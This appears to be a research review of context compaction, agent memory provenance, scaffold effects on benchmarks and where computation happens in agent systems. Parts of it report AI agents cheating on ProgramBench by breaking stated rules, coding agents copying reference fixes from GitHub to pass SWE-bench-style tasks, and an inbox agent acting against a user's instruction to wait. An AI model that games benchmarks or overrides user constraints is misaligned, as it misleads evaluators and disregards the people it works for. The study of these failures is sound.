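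To test whether compaction preserves instructions that users give during a session, Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. One model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another judged that the next summary conveyed 81 per cent of them. Descriptions of features to build were missing only 6.2 per cent of the time, but instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, were missing 35.9 per cent of the time, and exclusions, such as leaving a file alone, 36.8 per cent. An instruction to keep out of `tax.py` until Friday's audit is an exclusion, the kind most often missing.

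### Why 17 and 81 per cent can both be right

Differences in the kinds of constraint may explain only part of the gap between ConPACT and SWE-chat. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints describe features, and the agent can see many of those in the code. But even the SWE-chat instructions about how to work survived 64 per cent of the time, far above the 17 per cent in ConPACT.

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in GitHub issues, using real runs by coding agents. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them, so the artificiality of the inserted constraints does not explain much of the loss either.

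The most likely remaining cause is the summarisers themselves. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while most of ConPACT's summaries came from small or medium-sized open-weight models. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt did better than 81 per cent in two of the three settings. Position probably matters as well, since ConPACT usually places a constraint at the very start of a long history, whereas SWE-chat's users could add one at any time. The judging standards also differed, as Salle and colleagues' judge accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, while Wang and colleagues' judge was told to be strict about whether the summary stated it. A second judge put the SWE-chat loss at 24.5 per cent rather than 19.

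For someone using a strong model on a coding task, 81 per cent is the better guide. But that figure is an average, and results are considerably worse for the exclusions that a user most needs the agent to respect.

### Whether a dropped rule gets broken

Whether a rule is still in the context does not determine whether the agent follows it. Salle and colleagues caution that cheating in their ProgramBench runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why it started. Their more detailed count supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of the 12 runs in which it cheated. The two GPT models did so in only 1 of their 21 cheating runs, and in 15 the first violation came after a summary that had dropped the rule in question.

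Those 15 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the GPT models' summaries drop most of the rules anyway. A fairer comparison uses only runs with no cheating before the first compaction, and measures how often the agent broke each rule between one compaction and the next. The agent broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary omitted it and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary included it. The rate was roughly twice as high when the rule was omitted, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again and 26 of the 137 preserved ones, which is no more conclusive.

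The inbox experiment is therefore better evidence of harm, even though it used only one model and one task. It changed the message after compaction while holding the summary and mailbox fixed, which is the kind of intervention Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for.

### When two histories produce the same summary

Some losses are beyond the power of any later step to repair. Write *H* for the history and *C*(*H*) for its summary. There are many more possible histories than short summaries, so, as Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, point out, there must be different histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ with

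*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂).

Suppose that in *H*₁ the user asks for suggestions and tells the agent to wait, while in *H*₂ the user asks the agent to delete promotional emails. If both summaries read "delete promotional emails", the next call has the same input in both cases, so the model is equally likely to delete an email, however capable it is.

To recover lost information, Chai and colleagues save the model's KV cache for older material and bring back the parts that look relevant. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, this raised the success rate from 43.8 to 48.4 per cent.

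In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) work out how long a summary must be by treating compaction as one-way communication, a problem computer scientists have studied for decades. Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and Alice may send Bob a single message before she knows the question. In compaction, Alice is the summariser, her data is the history, and Bob is the later model call. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest summary that can answer a given set of questions, within a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do the same. The two problems are equivalent because a compaction method and a one-way protocol both consist of one function that turns data into a message and another that turns the message and a question into an answer.

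This lets us apply known results. For example, suppose an agent records which software packages a project depends on, its context is replaced with a summary, and a user later asks whether any of those packages is on a list of packages with security flaws. If the list could contain any package, the agent must be able to recover the project's exact set of packages from the summary. Tirmazi and colleagues show that this takes as much space, up to a constant factor, as storing the package names outright, however the summary is worded.

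They also prove that a newly written summary can need fewer bits than a selection of existing items. Suppose a catalogue has *n* items whose names need log₂ *n* bits each, and the later question is which of them appeared in the history. A generated summary can use one bit per item, set to 1 if the item appeared, for *n* bits in total. A method that can only keep or drop whole items needs *n* log₂ *n* bits in the worst case. With 1,024 items, the summary needs 1,024 bits and the selection needs up to 10,240.

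The theorems concern the most a summary could hold, and one written by a language model may hold less. In one test, Tirmazi and colleagues gave 15,000 items to Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was among them. The answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure that answers such questions with occasional false positives, did much better in the same space. The theorems also assume that the question is chosen without seeing the summary and that the context is compacted only once, and further compactions can only lose more information.

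None of this forced the summariser to omit "don't act until I tell you to" from the inbox summaries, which had room for the 29-character instruction.

### Memories that lose their source

Memory stores raise the same problem over a longer period, because an entry can outlast the conversation it came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies "authority collapse", in which an entry keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use. An agent might read in someone else's report that the user lives in Seattle and store "The user lives in Seattle". The entry may well be true, but it looks just like one that records the user's own words, and a later task may use it to change the user's profile.

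They built 350 pairs of histories that contain the same claim. In one history of each pair, the user states the claim. In the other, it comes only from a source that does not authorise the later action. They then tested seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations.

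That count makes the problem look worse than it is, because upgrading a single claim out of 350 is enough to put a combination among the 48. On average, the models stored 17.8 per cent of the unauthorised claims with more authority than their source gave them, left out 74 per cent, and kept 8.2 per cent with the limits intact. The one combination without a collapse had none because it stored none of the test claims. More worryingly, the models dropped the limits from about two thirds of the unauthorised claims they did keep.

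To test the effect on behaviour, Zhan and colleagues gave agents the bare claims with no source attached. The agents took the action in 50.3 per cent of cases where they should not have and 49.4 per cent of cases where they should have, as one would expect when two histories have the same summary. Naming the source in the text of the memory reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5 per cent. A separate authority label reduced them to 5.8 per cent, and the agents carried out slightly more of the authorised actions than before.

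Such a label is a provenance label like those Shah and Kathrotia attach at each transfer, and a person doesn't have to assign it. In a test of the whole process, a model traced each memory to its source message, and fixed rules turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, with no loss of authorised ones. The rules were crude, since they treated every tool result as unendorsed. A real system would ideally distinguish a bank's own records from a stranger's web page.

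*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) traces the danger to how a memory is phrased. When a memory stated flatly that Alice had administrator clearance, the agent granted access at a rate of 0.81, whether the memory gave no source, attributed the claim to a user or cited a forged official record. When the memory described the clearance as "recorded but never verified", the rate was close to zero. This differs somewhat from the finding by Zhan and colleagues that naming the source helped a little. Both results suggest that naming the source in the text is not a reliable safeguard, and that a summariser changes what the agent will do when it removes "apparently" or "according to the report".

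### Rewriting the same text again and again

Rewriting can lose information even when there is enough space to keep it all. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes an experiment in which 19 models made long series of edits to documents from 52 fields, including code, crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the content, and the other models had corrupted more.

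The errors were sparse and severe, so a person who checked a few of the edits could easily see nothing wrong. If the damage had been even, 25 per cent over 20 interactions would have meant losing about 1.4 per cent each time, which a user might never notice either. This failure differs from a summariser leaving something out, because the models were supposed to be editing the documents, and an error they introduced became part of the text for the next edit.

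Something similar happens to memories that an agent keeps revising. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports on agents that repeatedly condensed records of their past runs into written lessons. The lessons could help at first, but performance later fell, sometimes below that of the same agent with no memory. GPT-5.4 got worse at 19 ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, all of which it solves without a memory. The comparisons used the same past runs and varied how the agent condensed them, so the fault lies in the condensing and not in the runs. One cause was that agents drew general lessons from groups of runs that had little in common.

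### Summarising or masking

A scaffold can also shorten the context without rewriting anything. In masking, it replaces old tool outputs with a short note that they were omitted, and keeps the model's reasoning and tool calls. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool outputs make up about 84 per cent of the tokens in an average turn of one common coding agent, so masking saves many tokens. The paper compares masking with summarising on 500 software repairs. Masking kept the tool outputs from the last ten turns, while summarising kept those turns whole and condensed earlier ones 21 at a time.

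| Model | Full history: solved, cost per task | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

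These are 2025 models, and current ones solve far more of these tasks, but the comparison between methods is still informative. Masking did about as well as summarising, was cheaper in four of the five rows, and involved no paraphrase. Shortening the history clearly hurt performance only in the last row, where summarising hurt it more than masking did.

The evidence doesn't support the inference Shah and Kathrotia draw from this result and ConPACT, that rewriting causes the loss of constraints and shortening doesn't. Lindenbauer and colleagues measured how many tasks were solved, not whether constraints survived, and both of their methods kept the user's original request. In ConPACT, the two methods that shorten the history without paraphrasing it lost almost every constraint because they cut the user's words along with the rest. The loss of constraints therefore depends at least as much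 on what a scaffold removes as on whether it rewrites.

Tool outputs are fairly safe to remove, since an agent can usually read a file or run a test again. But a web page may have changed since the first read, and a test that fails at random may pass on the next run. Masking tool outputs also only slows the growth of the context, so a long enough run will still need a summary. That summary need not replace the user's messages, which take up very little space in many agent runs. In the inbox experiment, the whole opening request, including the instruction to wait, was 42 words long.

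## Which part of the system does the computing

The place that holds information, the place that transforms it and the part that makes the difference to the result can all be different. Coding agents can get through many compactions because their progress is on disk, but this doesn't explain what produced that progress. When the discount test failed, the faulty line `price - rate` was in a file, a Python process did the subtraction, and the minus sign made the answer 99.9 instead of 90.

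An investigator can see what a medium holds by reading a log or inspecting the disk. To find where a transformation happens, the investigator looks for the first state that holds the new value, then for the part of the system that read the old values and produced it. To find out whether a part affects the outcome, the investigator has to change that part and compare the results.

Research on agents mostly concerns the difference each part makes. In their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness and ask whether the bottleneck in performance lies in the model, the harness or the coupling between them. But the part that limits performance need not be the part that does the computing. For example, a bad telephone line could delay a ship's whole navigation team, even though the line doesn't calculate the ship's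 position.

### Why dropping two zeros gives the speed

Hutchins's neatest example of computing with simple tools is the three-minute rule, by which a navigator whose dividers span 1,500 yards between two fixes reads the speed off the yard scale as 15 knots. Let *D* be the distance in yards and *t* the time in minutes. With a nautical mile taken as 2,000 yards, the speed in knots is

*v* = (*D* / 2,000) ÷ (*t* / 60) = 3*D* / (100*t*).

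When *t* is 3, the threes cancel and *v* = *D* / 100. In decimal notation, removing two final zeros divides a number by 100, so 1500 becomes 15.

The trick depends on the interval and the units. After six minutes at the same speed, the dividers would reach 3,000, and the navigator would have to drop the last two zeros and halve the result. On a scale in metres, the three-minute span would end near 1,370, and dropping the last two digits would not give the speed.

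The time never appears as a number while the navigator works. It is built into the crew's routine, so nothing on the dividers or the scale would show an error in it. If the crew took the second fix 20 seconds late, the ship would have covered about 1,667 yards and the navigator would wrongly read nearly 17 knots.

Hutchins adds that the same span of the dividers on the same scale can be either a distance or a speed, depending on how the navigator reads the scale. Reading the scale is a learned practice.

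### Testing the argument

Hutchins concludes from cases like this that computation is the propagation of representational states across media. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A process that reliably turns two positions, three minutes apart, into the ship's speed computes that speed.
2. To explain how it does so, one has to name the steps that actually take place.
3. In those steps, a length passes from the chart to the dividers and from the dividers to the scale, where the navigator reads a number. Nobody divides a distance by a time.
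4. Each step brings a state in one medium into correspondence with a state in another.
5. So the computation consists of propagating states across media, and the navigator and the tools carry it out together.

The starting point is sound as long as "reliably" includes getting the right answer for other distances. A navigator who always answered "15 knots" would be right this time without computing anything. The dividers would have given 12 knots for a span of 1,200 yards.

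It also seems right to insist on the actual steps, because methods that give the same answer can go wrong in different ways. Another navigator could divide 0.75 miles by 0.05 hours on a calculator and also get 15, but the risk there would be a mistyped digit rather than a slip of the dividers.

The description of the steps is easier to doubt because it is a claim about what particular people do. An experienced navigator may have a good idea of the speed before the dividers reach the scale. Hutchins suggests that a navigator can tell from unusual tension in the hand that the span is an odd size. A critic could add that ignoring two zeros is a division by 100, whatever the navigator calls it. That seems true, but it doesn't seem to undermine the description, because the navigator can ignore the zeros without knowing why this works.

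The hardest problem is whether copying counts as computing, because two of the steps only copy a length, first from the chart to the dividers and then from the dividers to the scale. Counting all copying would mean that a photocopier computes, while counting none would exclude most of this computation. A reasonable answer is that copying is part of a computation when it brings a state to a place where another operation can use it. Moving the span to the yard scale puts it beside a printed label, without which there would be nothing to read. Many of the instructions in an electronic computer's processor also just move numbers.

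Even so, a chain that only copied states would end with the distance it began with. To compute a speed, some step has to produce a state that represents the speed. Defining computation as propagation alone is therefore too broad. This is another reason to prefer the longer definition that Halverson quotes, which also includes the creation and transformation of states. Most of the conclusion holds under that definition, since the navigator and the tools compute the speed together, though not every part of the chain transforms anything.

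### When somebody worked out the answer earlier

Suppose the navigator looks up the speed in a printed table. The table's makers did the divisions years ago, so one could say that they did the computing and the navigator only reads the result.

But the makers worked out only which speed goes with each distance in the table. They could not know how far this ship had travelled, so the navigator has to use that distance to find the line that applies now. *Cognitive Artifacts*, an encyclopaedia entry on objects that people make to aid thinking, notes that tables and charts let us bring together things we couldn't otherwise measure against each other. Here, the table matches distances in yards to speeds in knots before the navigator needs them.

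Errors show who did which part of the work. If the printer of a table mistakenly put a speed of 16 beside a distance of 1,500, every ship with that edition would get the same wrong speed at that distance, but the right one at 1,400. A navigator who reads the wrong line affects only one answer on one ship. The speed cards in the cockpit Hutchins describes divide the work in the same way.

Agents can also look up answers that people have already worked out. Benchmarks for coding agents often use real bugs from public projects, and the real repairs are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, threw away early runs because 71 per cent of those with DeepSeek and Qwen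 models had fetched the official fix. In such runs, the agents' scores counted repairs that programmers had worked out. The agents did have to find the right fix and apply it, but the benchmark was supposed to measure whether they could work out a fix themselves.

### Adding up a column in two ways

A correct answer can give no indication of how an agent produced it. In an invented example, a user asks an agent for the total of `refunds.csv`, a file of 20,000 amounts, one per line, such as 48.20. The agent correctly replies 1,003,482.15. It could have read all the rows into its context and added them, or it could have written a short script. The token counts below are estimates that assume four tokens per row.

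| Route | State | Medium | Operation | Operator | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Request to open the file | Model output | Write a tool call | Model | 30 |
| Reading | The amounts as text | Context window | Copy from the disk | Scaffold | 80,000 |
| Reading | The total | Model output | Add the amounts | Model | 10 |
| Script | A rule for adding the amounts | Model output, then a file | Write the code | Model | 60 |
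| Script | The amounts as numbers | Process memory | Load the file and convert the text | Python interpreter | 0 |
| Script | A running total | Process memory | Add 20,000 times | Python interpreter | 0 |
| Script | The printed total | Context window | Copy the output | Scaffold | 10 |
| Script | The total in the reply | Model output | Copy | Model | 10 |

Reading the amounts takes about 80,040 tokens, and using the script takes about 80. The user's request, the agent's reply and the file that stores the amounts are the same in both cases. Only the intermediate states show that the model did the adding in the first case and the interpreter did it in the second.

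Changing the file would also show whether the model or a script computed the total. Suppose someone raises one amount on the disk by $10. If the model is doing the adding, and the change comes after the agent has read the file but before it replies, the reply stays the same because the model is working from its copy. If a script is doing the adding, and the change comes just before it runs, the total rises by exactly $10. Their mistakes also differ. A model adding thousands of numbers might be off by a different amount each time, while a script that wrongly treats the first line as a heading will leave out the same refund on every run.

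On the reading route, the model could write a running total after every row so that anyone could check each addition. At about eight tokens per total, this would add another 160,000 tokens. If the model wrote only the answer, it would do all the adding internally and leave no outside record of the steps.

In the script route, the interpreter computes the total from the amounts, but the model still does some computing when it turns the English request into a program. If the file had a tax column and the model chose it by mistake, the interpreter would correctly add up the wrong column. The answer to which part did the computing therefore depends on which computation is meant.

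### A scaffold that plays Battleship

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, measured this division of labour in a version of Battleship. The player must find 14 ship squares on an eight-by-eight board, using up to 40 shots and 15 questions about where the ships are. A noise rate of 10 per cent makes some of the player's observations wrong.

Jung and Son built the scaffold in layers. The lowest layer keeps 500 arrangements of the ships that fit the observations so far, and fires at the square most likely to be a hit. The planning layer simulates each possible shot or question and chooses the one that should narrow down the arrangements most. Another layer follows fixed rules for changing tactics when its predictions keep failing. Only the top layer uses a language model, which may propose the change of tactics instead.

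They compared these with language models that played without any of this machinery. Each player had 54 games, on 18 boards.

| Player | Turns that call a language model | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 0 |
| gpt-5-nano alone | 100% | 16 |
| gpt-5-mini alone | 100% | 42 |
| Lowest layer | 0% | 27 |
| With planning | 0% | 40 |
| With rules for changing tactics | 0% | 30 |
| With a language model for changing tactics | 4.3% | 29 |

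Planning raised the win rate by 24.1 percentage points without calling a language model. The 95 per cent intervals for the two lowest layers overlap slightly, although Jung and Son say they do not: one runs up to 62.9 per cent and the other starts at 61.1. The effect is probably real anyway. If the 54 games are treated as independent, which is a generous assumption with only 18 boards, a gap of 13 wins would occur by chance about one time in a hundred.

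On its own, gpt-5-mini won 42 games, and the planning code won 40. The two systems play about equally well, but a language model chooses every shot in the first and ordinary code does in the second. This is the same contrast as in the earlier example of the column of refunds, here with real data.

Jung and Son conclude that most of the agent's competence is in the scaffold. That is true of their system, but it is weak evidence about agents in general, because Battleship suits exact calculation and the scaffold rarely called the small model in its top layer. The drop from 40 wins to about 30 is also hard to interpret, because the upper layers asked about eight questions a game and the planning layer asked twelve. Jung and Son mention an earlier Battleship system in which Llama-4-Scout wrote small programs to generate questions for a statistical scaffold. That system scored 0.764 on a measure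 of shooting accuracy, while their own layers reached at most 0.557 and Llama-4-Scout alone scored 0.353. The boards were different, but a model that plays poorly alone may still contribute a good deal when a scaffold uses it to generate questions.

### What a loop can compute and a single call cannot

Hutchins said that each step of the fix cycle is trivial for the person who performs it. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, prove something similar about scaffolds. For some tasks, a model can do every step and the scaffold can complete the task by calling the model repeatedly, but no model of a certain kind can complete it in one go.

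The task is to determine whether one place can be reached from another along one-way roads. The input is an *N* × *N* grid *A*, where *A*ᵤᵥ is 1 if a road leads from *u* to *v* and 0 if not. The model only has to answer questions of the form "is there a road from *u* to *v*?", which it does by looking up one entry in the grid.

The scaffold keeps a list of the places it has reached, initially just the starting point. It picks an unchecked place from the list, asks the model whether a road leads directly from there to each other place, and adds any new places it can reach. It repeats this until it reaches the destination or has no places left to check. For *N* places, this takes at most *N*² questions and memory proportional to *N*. If the only roads lead from *a* to *b*, from *b* to *c* and from *c* to *d*, the scaffold finds that *d* is reachable from *a*, although the model correctly answered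 that no road leads directly from *a* to *d*.

Suppose a model has to answer from the whole grid at once. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits in the class TC⁰ can compute anything such a model can. These circuits have fixed depth and reasonable size, and their gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess. If a TC⁰ circuit could always find the route, TC⁰ circuits could solve every problem in NL. Complexity theorists widely believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion that a transformer can't always find the route at once depends on that belief.

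A little written reasoning does not help. Suppose the model may write *c* log₂ *n* tokens before answering, where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is any constant. With an alphabet of *k* symbols, the number of texts it could write is

*k*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = *n*^(*c* log₂ *k*),

which grows only as a power of *n*. A circuit can check all of them side by side, and this adds just two layers to its depth.

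However, longer reasoning can help, which limits the theorem's practical significance. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ *n* is only about 20, while current models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. The theorem also covers all possible maps, including enormous ones, so it does not rule out that a reasoning model can handle any map a user is likely to give it.

The scaffold seems to make the whole system more powerful, although Gai and colleagues describe it as giving the base model more power. The model still looks up single entries, and a line of code could replace it. The search happens in the loop and in the list of places reached. The theorem is therefore good support for Hutchins's claim that trivial steps in the right order can add up to something none of them can do, but it is weaker evidence about what scaffolds do for capable language models.

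The experiments in the same paper come closer to that. In one, a small model learned to work through arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, but wrote down only the first steps before answering. With a scaffold that sampled 16 candidates for each next step and kept one that a checker approved, accuracy was high however few steps the model had learned to write. Without the scaffold, accuracy was lower until the model wrote 19 of the 20 steps, when it jumped to the same level. But the checker had the correct next step, so it did some of the arithmetic.

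In a second experiment, on competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B solved 43.6 per cent of the problems when it was called 85 times in a tree that proposed and combined solutions. A copy trained on transcripts of such trees, but answering in one pass, levelled off at about 36 per cent. Training a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, closed the gap. The same gain can come from a loop around the model or from a larger model, and in the arithmetic task it came from more written steps.

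### How 0.3 per cent and 28 points can both be right

Studies that compare whole agents seem to differ widely on how much the scaffold matters. Dan and colleagues ran three models in each of three scaffolds on the 642 repaired tasks of their benchmark. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
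|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task accounted for 31.7 per cent of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.65 per cent and the scaffold for 0.29 per cent. Particular pairings of model and scaffold added 0.36 per cent, and the remaining 65 per cent was variation between runs that none of these explained.

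*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. On the harder of two levels, the model answered 56 per cent correctly in a simple loop and 84 per cent in a scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing.

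Much of the contrast comes from the units. If two scaffolds have success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each makes half the attempts, the scaffold's share of the variance is

((*p*₁ − *p*₂) / 2)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the average of the two rates. For 84 and 56 per cent, this is 0.0196 / 0.21, or about 9 per cent. So even a 28-point effect, which nobody would call small, explains less than a tenth of the variance in single attempts. The denominator includes everything that makes one attempt succeed and another fail, and most of that is the difficulty of the question and luck.

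The same calculation works in the other direction. Averaged over the models in the table, the three scaffolds scored 94.3, 92.2 and 95.2 per cent. That three-point spread gives a share of about 0.28 per cent, very close to the published figure. The share could hardly have been much larger, because these models solved nearly everything in any scaffold.

The two studies also differ in substance, and the 28-point gap should be read with caution. A software fault spoiled many of the Claude runs in the more structured scaffolds. The gap for Opus is 14 points if those runs count as failures and 28 if they are left out. Leaving them out is sensible, but if the fault tended to occur on harder questions, doing so inflates the structured scaffolds' scores. The simple loop also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the structure of the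 loop. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points on the same questions.

A scaffold's effect can be large for individual models and still cancel out when averaged across them. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on 445 tasks, apparently because the model's responses hit a length limit and OpenCode did not continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-swe-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the rest. Averaged over all seven models, no two scaffolds differed by more than 1.5 points on the hardest tasks.

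They also ran many of the same combinations twice, which most earlier studies had not done. On the hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and so did running the same scaffold again. Some published gaps between scaffolds are probably just this run-to-run noise, but noise cannot easily explain all of them. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) averaged three runs of each combination on 350 tasks and still found a gap of 24.3 points between scaffolds using the model Qwen 3.6-flash.

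Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why more tasks won't settle the matter. Let σ²_M be the variance between models and σ²_MA the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better. With *n* scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is at most

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / *n*).

If the two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, that is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks there are. Across their benchmarks, rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84.

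A variance share depends on the models, scaffolds and tasks in a study. Adding a much weaker model raises the model's share, and adding a scaffold that some models can barely operate raises the scaffold's share. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, report that a small model, gemma4:e2b, scored 0.821 in the scaffold they had built for such models and 0.271 in the best of three others. Scaffolds can matter even when their share is small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) attributes about 0.5 per cent of the variance in safety results to the scaffold, but warns against concluding from this that scaffolds are safe. Differences in a scaffold's effect between benchmarks explained about three times as much of the variance.

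The evidence is mixed on whether better models need less help. Wang and Huang's *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that, in a comparison of ten models, a fuller scaffold helped stronger models less with repairing bugs and more with open-ended work on a codebase. In Starace's experiment, Opus gained more from structure on the harder questions than the smaller Claude models did.

Scaffolds often affect token use more clearly than success rate. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, with nearly the same success rate. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold with the same model. Liu and Han report that the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and were not significantly better.

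### Why removing a part does not locate the work

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system and measure how the result changes. This is the standard way to find out how much a scaffold's result depends on a given part, but it doesn't show where the computing takes place.

Wang and Huang's scaffold has a rule that blocks a model from repeating the same action. The rule writes no files and solves no part of any task. But when they removed it from a system with a 0.75-billion-parameter model, the average score fell by 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent produced none of the required files on eight of 18 tasks.

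Conversely, removing a part may not change the result even though that part supplied it in the original run. Dan and colleagues' frontier model copied 351 solutions from GitHub, and it still solved 237 of those tasks with GitHub blocked. Judged by ablation alone, GitHub made no difference to those 237. But the model copied those solutions in the original runs and worked them out itself only when GitHub was blocked. This is the pre-emption problem from the tests on single pieces of information, applied to a whole part of the system.

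The effects of removing parts also can't be added up to divide the credit among them. In the script route for the refunds, removing either the model or the interpreter loses the whole total, so by that measure each is worth 100 per cent and together they are worth 200. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four scaffolds with four models, points out that a scaffold can raise scores by contributing part of the solution itself. A higher score with the scaffold in place doesn't show whether the scaffold did this or merely let the model do its own work properly.

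To find where the computing happens, an investigator needs access to the intermediate states and a way to change them. In the script route, the investigator could pause the process halfway through the file, add $10 to the running total in its memory and let it continue. If the printed total is $10 higher, that process was doing the adding. In the reading route, there is no running total to change unless the model has written one down.

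## Computation inside the model that leaves no outside record

Hutchins traced a ship's crew by following what an observer could see. The most serious objection to tracing an agent this way is that much of the work may happen inside the model, where an observer can't see it. For example, when a model adds up a file of 20,000 refunds and writes only the answer, the log contains the amounts that went into the call and the number that came out, but not the steps in between.

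The objection also gets stronger as models improve, because a model that does in one call what used to take twenty leaves a trace with only one step. Hutchins could follow how a ship's crew fixed its position because the work took a chain of small steps. If one sailor had been able to tell the position just by looking at the coast, Hutchins would have had almost nothing to follow.

Hutchins faced a version of this problem with pilots, whose memories he couldn't inspect. He argued that a description of what happens outside the pilots also specifies the tasks each pilot faces, and is sometimes detailed enough to limit what can be going on inside. For example, when a pilot sets a speed bug, the card shows 227, and a few seconds later the bug is at 227. In between, the pilot must have held three digits in mind and found their place on the scale, perhaps by counting ticks, since not every tick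 has a number beside it. The description doesn't show whether the pilot read one speed at a time or read several and held them all in mind, which is harder and more easily disrupted.

Some of this applies to a model. When the shop's agent emailed a customer the price of 85, the outside record narrowed the likely sources to the printed price and the discount rate in the context.

Hutchins could combine a description of the task with what psychologists already knew about the limits of human memory, and so also predict errors such as swapped digits. Nobody has an equally good account of which operations are easy for a model, and it may add two numbers in a way that no person would. A description of the task therefore rules out fewer possibilities for what happens inside the model. The firmest limits on what a model can compute without leaving an outside record come from its architecture.

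### What happens between the input and the next token

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which revise them. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In each layer, a step called attention lets a position in the text take in information from earlier positions. The layer computes a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ for every position *j*, and a query *q*ᵢ for the position *i* that it is updating. The weight that *i* gives to *j* is

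αᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of a key and the sum covers position *i* and everything before it. The layer combines the values in these proportions and adds the result to the list at *i*. A further step then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

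When the model reaches the words "the price is" in the email, the query at that position may match the key at the printed 85. If it does, attention passes the value from the 85 to the current position, and 85 becomes the likely next token. This is an example of propagation in Hutchins's sense that happens inside the network.

Each position in the text draws only on itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The server can therefore save them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache lasts between tokens and sometimes between calls. The weights used to compute the keys and values are the same in every run.

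An ordinary run doesn't change the model's weights, so they can't hold information specific to that run. If a shop set its discount rate yesterday, the rate must have come in through the input. But the weights can supply anything the model learned in training, such as the published fix for an old bug, without any transfer that a log could record.

In normal use, a model's weights and full input determine its activations and cache. These inner states are mostly unrecorded, but unlike a pilot's unspoken thoughts, they can be recovered, apart from small rounding differences, by anyone who has the weights and the input and runs the call again. Customers who rent the model over the internet don't have the weights, so often only the provider can recover them.

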